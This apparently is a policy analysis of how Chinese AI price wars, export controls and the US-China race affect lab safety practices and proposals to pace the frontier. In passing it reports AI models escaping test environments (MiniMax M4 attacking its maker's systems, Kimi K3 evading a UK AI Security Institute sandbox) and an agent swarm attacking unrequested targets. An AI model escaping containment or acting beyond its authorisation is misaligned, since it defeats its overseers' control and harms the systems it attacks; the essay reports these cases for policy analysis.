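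MiniMax went further with M4. It removed some capabilities from the public version and will offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The company says the model broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly reported breaks, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and escaped from a test environment to attack MiniMax's own systems.

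This resembles one of three scenarios in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, an essay on what China might do with a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. In that scenario, ministries and trusted companies get access before the public. In the other two, the model is either released with almost no restrictions or never leaves the labs and ministries.

Restrictions cost a lab money if they make its model less useful or drive customers to a rival. But delaying the release of a model's weights can be profitable. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, which it promised by 4 November (Willison, 2026). In the meantime, no other cloud company could sell the model. A delay alone is therefore weak evidence that a lab gave up money for safety. Removing a capability that customers want, as Moonshot and MiniMax did, is stronger evidence.

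### Rules and evaluators

Price competition would have less effect on safety spending if every lab had to meet the same safety standard. China already requires labs to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they can legally launch a public chatbot, so they comply even in a price war. These rules focus on illegal and politically sensitive content.

Official documents have gradually added more extreme AI risks. The government's first AI safety framework, in September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A 2025 version added preventing loss of control to its principles, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Thorbecke reports that a third version followed in September 2026 and that officials are planning a law covering the whole life cycle of AI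 systems.

These frameworks offer guidance but do not require a lab to prove that its model is safe from such risks before release. The May 2026 guidelines for AI agents are more specific. Developers must improve their ability to detect, stop and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. But Chinese standards still let developers choose whether to commission outside safety assessments.

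In the race model, a team that takes extra precautions when its rivals don't becomes less likely to win, which may explain why labs focus so much more on content than on loss of control. A mandatory test for hacking or biological risks would remove most of that disadvantage among Chinese labs, though foreign competitors might still gain.

China also has growing technical expertise in testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institution, trains its own models and runs OpenCompass, which compares models on hundreds of tests. The lab also studies how models work internally and the safety of AI in robots. According to Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo sees this as a major change from treating safety as content moderation. He also describes a network of other institutions, including a Beijing institute that studies catastrophic risks.

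Triolo's optimism and Graylin's account of indifferent labs are compatible because they mostly concern different organisations. The Shanghai laboratory has expertise, but there is little public evidence that it has the legal power to examine a company's model before release. It also develops models that compete with those it might evaluate. Companies can ignore a test they dislike unless a regulator acts on it.

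Outside testers can still find problems after release. Thorbecke reports that researchers at a Shanghai lab linked to Fudan University studied five prominent open-weight models and saw early signs of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control. In August 2026, when anyone could already download Kimi K3, the model got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

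### Do export controls make labs less careful?

Several people told Graylin that American chip controls damage safety, because labs with too little compute cut corners on testing. They argued that if Washington cared about safety, it would let China have more chips. They also want those chips for other reasons, so their argument needs independent support.

Price competition could plausibly reduce spending on some kinds of safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or studying how it makes decisions, can take a lot of compute. Adapting models to Chinese chips also takes up engineers' time. A company that can barely finish its next model on time may give safety researchers only the compute and engineering time that are left over.

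Basic testing is much cheaper. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 agent tasks to look for dangerous behaviour, and each uses a million tokens. The lab in the earlier pricing example can produce those 10 billion tokens in six minutes, so repeating the tests a hundred times would take ten hours. Expert staff and the delay to a release are likely to cost more than the chips, and publishing the results takes almost no compute.

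A chip shortage also doesn't prevent a lab from choosing its priorities. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China could gather enough chips in one place to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 chips, despite a large national shortage. American runs have grown since then, and Chinese labs have lost some access to chips abroad. But a lab that can find tens of thousands of chips for training could reserve a small share for safety.

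The timing also counts against the argument, because Chinese labs announced more safety measures in the autumn of 2026, just as their access to chips was getting worse. Late that November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described labs under pressure from chip controls and limits on copying American models. DeepSeek published its policy less than a week later. It had just raised far more money than it originally wanted, so a lack of cash was not the obstacle either.

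None of this shows that chip controls improve safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, more expensive compute can either improve or worsen safety, and a lab could publish a good policy while cutting the research behind it. The controls may well reduce the amount of expensive safety research in China, but they poorly explain why labs published results for so few of their models.

### Do richer American labs do better?

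The leading American labs charge higher prices and have much more compute, so they provide a rough comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually publish safety reports for their most important models, but SemiAnalysis's count covers only Chinese companies, so it cannot measure the difference between the two groups.

American practice is also uneven. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its safety documentation, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider it a frontier model. That December, the Future of Life Institute graded Meta and xAI in the same D range as the Chinese labs. Meta was one of the most profitable companies in the world, so a lack of money cannot explain its grade.

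American labs also mostly judge their own safety, a weakness they share with DeepSeek's ethics committee. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticises a system in which OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are good enough and every frontier lab decides what to release and when.

The labs also differ in how early in development they take precautions. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed its next training run from November 2026 to January 2027. The measures that 凤凰网科技 lists for DeepSeek apply to release. A lab that takes no precautions until release has already run the risk that a dangerous model will escape or that someone will steal it.

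Comparing companies within China also weakens the argument that price wars reduce safety spending. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu could all fund safety testing with money from their other businesses, yet they were among the nine companies whose combined disclosure rate was 3.6%. Weak legal requirements and customers who rarely ask for such tests probably matter more than thin margins.

The improvement in late 2026 has several possible explanations. Prices for the best Chinese models had risen, which gave some labs more money for safety. But models had also become more dangerous, Beijing had issued a new safety framework, and several labs were preparing to go public. Another round of deep price cuts would help separate these causes. If price competition is the main problem, such cuts should make safety reports rarer at labs that depend on selling AI, such as Zhipu and MiniMax, but not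 at Tencent or Alibaba.

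## How does Chinese competition change race pressure on the United States?

Race pressure is the incentive to move faster or accept more risk because a rival might get ahead. Chinese labs put this pressure on American labs by taking customers with cheap models and by staying only months behind at the frontier. They also give American politicians and executives an argument against slowing down. A price war can leave a lab with less money to spend even as a shrinking lead gives it a reason to spend more.

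### The price cuts of summer 2026

OpenAI cut the prices of two of its GPT-5.6 models on 30 July 2026, three weeks after launching them, and cut the price of the third and most capable, Sol, three weeks after that. The new prices in the table come from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The old prices are calculated from the size of the cuts.

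| Model | Date of cut | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna (cheapest) | 30 July | $1.00 to $0.20 | $6.00 to $1.20 |
| Terra | 30 July | $2.50 to $2.00 | $15 to $12 |
| Sol (most capable) | 21 August | $5 to $4 | $30 to $20 |

Sol's new price was a promotion that OpenAI guaranteed only until 21 November. Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5 model. Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its best model, Fable 5.

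OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to efficiency. Sol, under human direction, had rewritten some of the software that runs the models, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If these gains are separate, together they lower the cost of a token by about 30%. That would cover Terra's price cut and most of Sol's, but not Luna's 80% cut. OpenAI also cites years of earlier improvements, and Luna may have had a large margin at launch.

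Falling costs let OpenAI cut prices, but without competitors it could have kept the savings. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that cost-conscious customers were switching to Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, against $10 for Sonnet 5. Sol had cost about twice as much as Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, until the August cut reduced the difference to about 40%.

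American rivals were cutting prices too. VentureBeat's *AI price wars* notes that OpenAI's July cuts came a few days after Anthropic released Opus 5 and Google released two cheap Gemini models. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called costs "a huge issue". Competition probably explains much of Luna's cut, because customers have the most alternatives for simple work. The public evidence doesn't show how much of that competition was Chinese.

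American labs have also lost more usage than revenue. Liu reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task types. A Los Angeles entrepreneur told Liu that GLM-5.2 matched Claude for about 70% of his daily work. If the other 30% is the difficult part, Anthropic may keep most of his spending.

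### Do thinner margins slow the race?

Suppose an American lab sells $20 billion of tokens a year that cost $8 billion to produce, which leaves $12 billion for research. If it cuts its prices by a third and its cost per token falls by 30%, the same sales volume leaves $7.7 billion, and the lab must sell about 55% more tokens to get back to $12 billion.

If sales don't grow, the lab is $4.3 billion short. If it had been spending $400 million on safety, closing the whole safety programme would cover less than a tenth of the shortfall, so the lab would still have to train smaller models or find new investors. If it cut all research in proportion, it would do about a third less of both safety work and training. A price war can therefore slow the race and reduce safety spending at once, and the outcome for safety depends on whether the pace of the race or safety spending falls faster.

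Investors may prevent the slowdown, however. They can cover a lab's shortfall for years if they expect it to lead later, and they have more reason to insist that it lead when cheap Chinese models have made weaker models unprofitable. Chinese competition could therefore reduce American labs' revenue while giving them more reason to spend investors' money on staying ahead.

### How much delay does a lead buy?

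In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

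In his three-step plan, labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if labs used the time well.

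*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects could pass them if they slowed down more.

Suppose American labs lead by L months, and each month of American delay also delays Chinese labs by a fraction s of a month, because they learn from American models and research. An American delay of D months reduces the lead by D × (1 − s) months, so the lead is gone when D = L ÷ (1 − s).

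| American lead | Longest delay if none of it passes to China | If half passes to China | If three-quarters passes to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

The United States has recently led China by about seven months on average. It could therefore take one of Amodei's extra years without falling behind only if the delay also slowed China by at least 42% as much, or about five months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

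The safeguards against distillation lengthen the American lead but also make Chinese labs less dependent on American progress. If they raised the lead from seven months to nine and reduced the share of an American delay that passes to China from 50% to 25%, the longest the United States could delay without falling behind would drop from 14 months to 12.

Few American politicians would agree to use up the whole lead, but some precautions would take much less than a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at tenfold and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. A 2% loss would shrink that advantage to about 9.8-fold.

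Parrack (2026) also thinks the lead in months is the wrong measure in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He estimates the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and argues that it will matter more as AI does more of the work, because more chips can run more AI researchers and workers. On this view, the United States could lose a few months in model quality and still have the stronger position.

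Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies cannot. If three American labs each had a third of the American total, each would still have three times as much computing power as all of China. In practice they have less than that, because cloud companies use many of their chips for other customers. But China would struggle to combine chips scattered among hundreds of small data centres. The more serious danger is that export controls fail during a slowdown, because the argument depends on the American advantage in chips.

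### Amodei's second essay and his critics

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside labs, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic took some first steps itself, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed training its next model.

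A delay at Anthropic reduces the United States' lead very little, because OpenAI and Google can keep going. Anthropic mainly risks falling behind its American competitors. A single lab therefore has a strong reason to want a law that binds the others, whatever it believes about China.

Leavy (2026) criticizes Amodei in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and agrees with President Trump, who responded to Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI, wins". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, but objects that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself.

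Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks what the United States would lead in and how long the lead would last. A country with better benchmark scores still needs factories, minerals and trained soldiers to field drones. He also warns that a very large American lead could make conflict more likely. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to a decisive advantage, it might act against Taiwan or American interests before the advantage became permanent. This is a problem for any plan that relies on widening the lead first to make a slowdown safe.

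### Beijing's answer

Amodei's first essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Beijing responded mostly to these requests. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry read the essay as a sign that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-backed Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook", according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

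Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to widen the American lead at China's expense. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both points are fair. A government has little reason to join a slowdown designed to keep it behind, and Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

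Despite these replies, Beijing may still take the risks seriously. Castillo and Chan (2026) note in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Beijing could accept some safety measures while still refusing to stay behind the United States in AI.

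### What if Washington has the wrong rival in mind?

According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials in 2021 and 2022 first considered how to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. Their concern then narrowed to China, an authoritarian state that might build AGI first, and led to the chip controls of October 2022. Lin writes that China's 2017 AI plan now features in practically every congressional briefing on the subject, and that Washington has responded on the assumption that China is in a deliberate, state-run sprint.

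The evidence fits that assumption poorly. Beijing's targets are for AI adoption, and the national AI fund put less than 2% of its money into the country's most famous lab. Different uses of the term "AGI" add to the confusion. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs generally define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. An American official who hears that Moonshot's mission is AGI may imagine something closer to a decisive weapon.

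A small example shows how such a mistake can start a race. The numbers are how good each outcome is for the United States.

| | China is careful | China sprints |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 10 | 0 |
| United States sprints | 7 | 4 |

Being careful is the better choice if the chance of a Chinese sprint is below about 43%. Suppose the true chance is 20%, but officials believe it is 60%. They will choose to sprint, for an expected value of 6.4, when being careful would have given 8. If China responds by sprinting too, the value falls to 4, and the officials will conclude that their estimate was right.

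Officials can also make the opposite mistake. If the true chance is 60% and they believe it is 20%, they will be careful and get an expected payoff of 4, instead of the 5.2 they would get by sprinting. Beijing's priorities could also change, and state-owned companies have recently put far more money into DeepSeek. The reason to be cautious about the "sprint" story is that acting on it can make it true.

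Lin's account of a brutal domestic market is also only partly reassuring, because labs that race out of fear of one another will keep racing even if Beijing has no interest in AGI. An agreement between governments would have to restrain private companies, which Beijing has struggled to do in solar and electric cars.

American politicians and companies also use competition with China to argue for different policies. Trump uses it to reject a slowdown, while Amodei uses it to support export controls that would make a slowdown feasible. The competition also supports Anthropic's own position. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that fear of more advanced Chinese AI is part of Amodei's case for his company helping the United States. The threat can still be real, but companies and politicians would have reasons to emphasise it even if China were two years behind.

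### The September summit

Xi visited Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay. On 25 September the White House said the two countries would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes a summit with few breakthroughs, at which Xi said AI must develop under human control. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

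Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November. The name uses the White House's preferred term for AI, which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use. It is unclear whether the dialogue had met by early December. The American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, so Washington was adding to the pressure on Chinese labs while the new channel was still being set up.

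An incident channel between the United States and China could help even if it does nothing to slow development. If an AI agent from one country attacks a power company in the other, officials need a way to find out quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But the channel would not reduce each side's uncertainty about how fast the other is moving, which feeds the race.

People who want more from the talks disagree about where to start. The Center for American Progress wanted the two countries to share their concerns about losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate the pace of development. After speaking to people in the Chinese industry in July, Graylin thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far. He saw better prospects for cooperation against criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Xi's remarks, and DeepSeek's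 decision in December to include loss of control in its risk policy, suggest the subject has become easier to raise since July.

### Which responses would reduce the pressure?

Older Chinese industries recovered more easily from losing customers than from losing inputs. The solar industry recovered from the loss of American and European sales because Beijing could create a market at home. Chipmakers had no substitute for foreign equipment, so American restrictions slowed them for years, even though the same restrictions brought them customers.

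Export controls on AI chips are more like the second case. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most important factor the United States can control in keeping its lead. Amodei backs three bills to tighten the controls, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would put stricter chip export limits into law. Chan would keep the controls but put most of the effort into strengthening American AI. Lin calls the controls "a depreciating asset" and would concentrate on closing smuggling routes and coordinating with allies. Graylin expects each further tightening to achieve less, because Chinese labs have organised themselves around the shortage.

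Controls reduce race pressure only if the United States uses the added lead time to be more careful. A lab with an extra three months of lead could spend them on safety work or on getting further ahead. Controls also give Beijing a reason to distrust any American proposal to slow down.

Barriers that keep Chinese AI out of the American market would limit Chinese capabilities less. A ban could stop companies from buying tokens from Moonshot, which would hurt Chinese labs because foreign customers are their main source of growth. But it would be hard to stop people from running open weights they have already downloaded. A ban would also protect American labs' profits, which they might spend on racing faster.

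Lin warns that broad blacklists, which treat every Chinese AI company as an arm of the state, could also push private companies towards the state, as the shortage of computing power has already done with DeepSeek. He would judge companies by their actual ties to the state, such as the share of revenue from government contracts, and would support Western open-weight models as an alternative to Chinese ones. However, cheap American models would put just as much pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices as cheap Chinese ones.

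Shared testing standards would address the race more directly by letting each side see some of what the other is doing. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai supported an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another proposal was to agree on what counts as an AI incident, how to report one, and how serious it must be before one country alerts the other. The precedent for this proposal was the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 while they were still adversaries.

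China's industrial record gives this approach some support. Beijing has struggled to curb price wars by asking companies for restraint, but its technical standards for car batteries applied to every manufacturer and gave none of them an advantage. A required test for dangerous AI capabilities could work the same way. By contrast, Chinese contacts told Graylin that Beijing might press its companies to compete less aggressively abroad. Given the results of two years of the anti-involution campaign, Washington should not concede much in return for that promise.

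The Chinese side wants something in return, above all the removal of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent from American blacklists. Sceptics reply that this would give China real capability in exchange for goodwill. Graylin suggests trying it with a few less-sensitive companies, since Washington could relist them. But his Chinese contacts doubted that the United States would keep its side of a bargain. He also sees no American negotiator with enough standing in both capitals, and no coalition in Washington that would defend an agreement.
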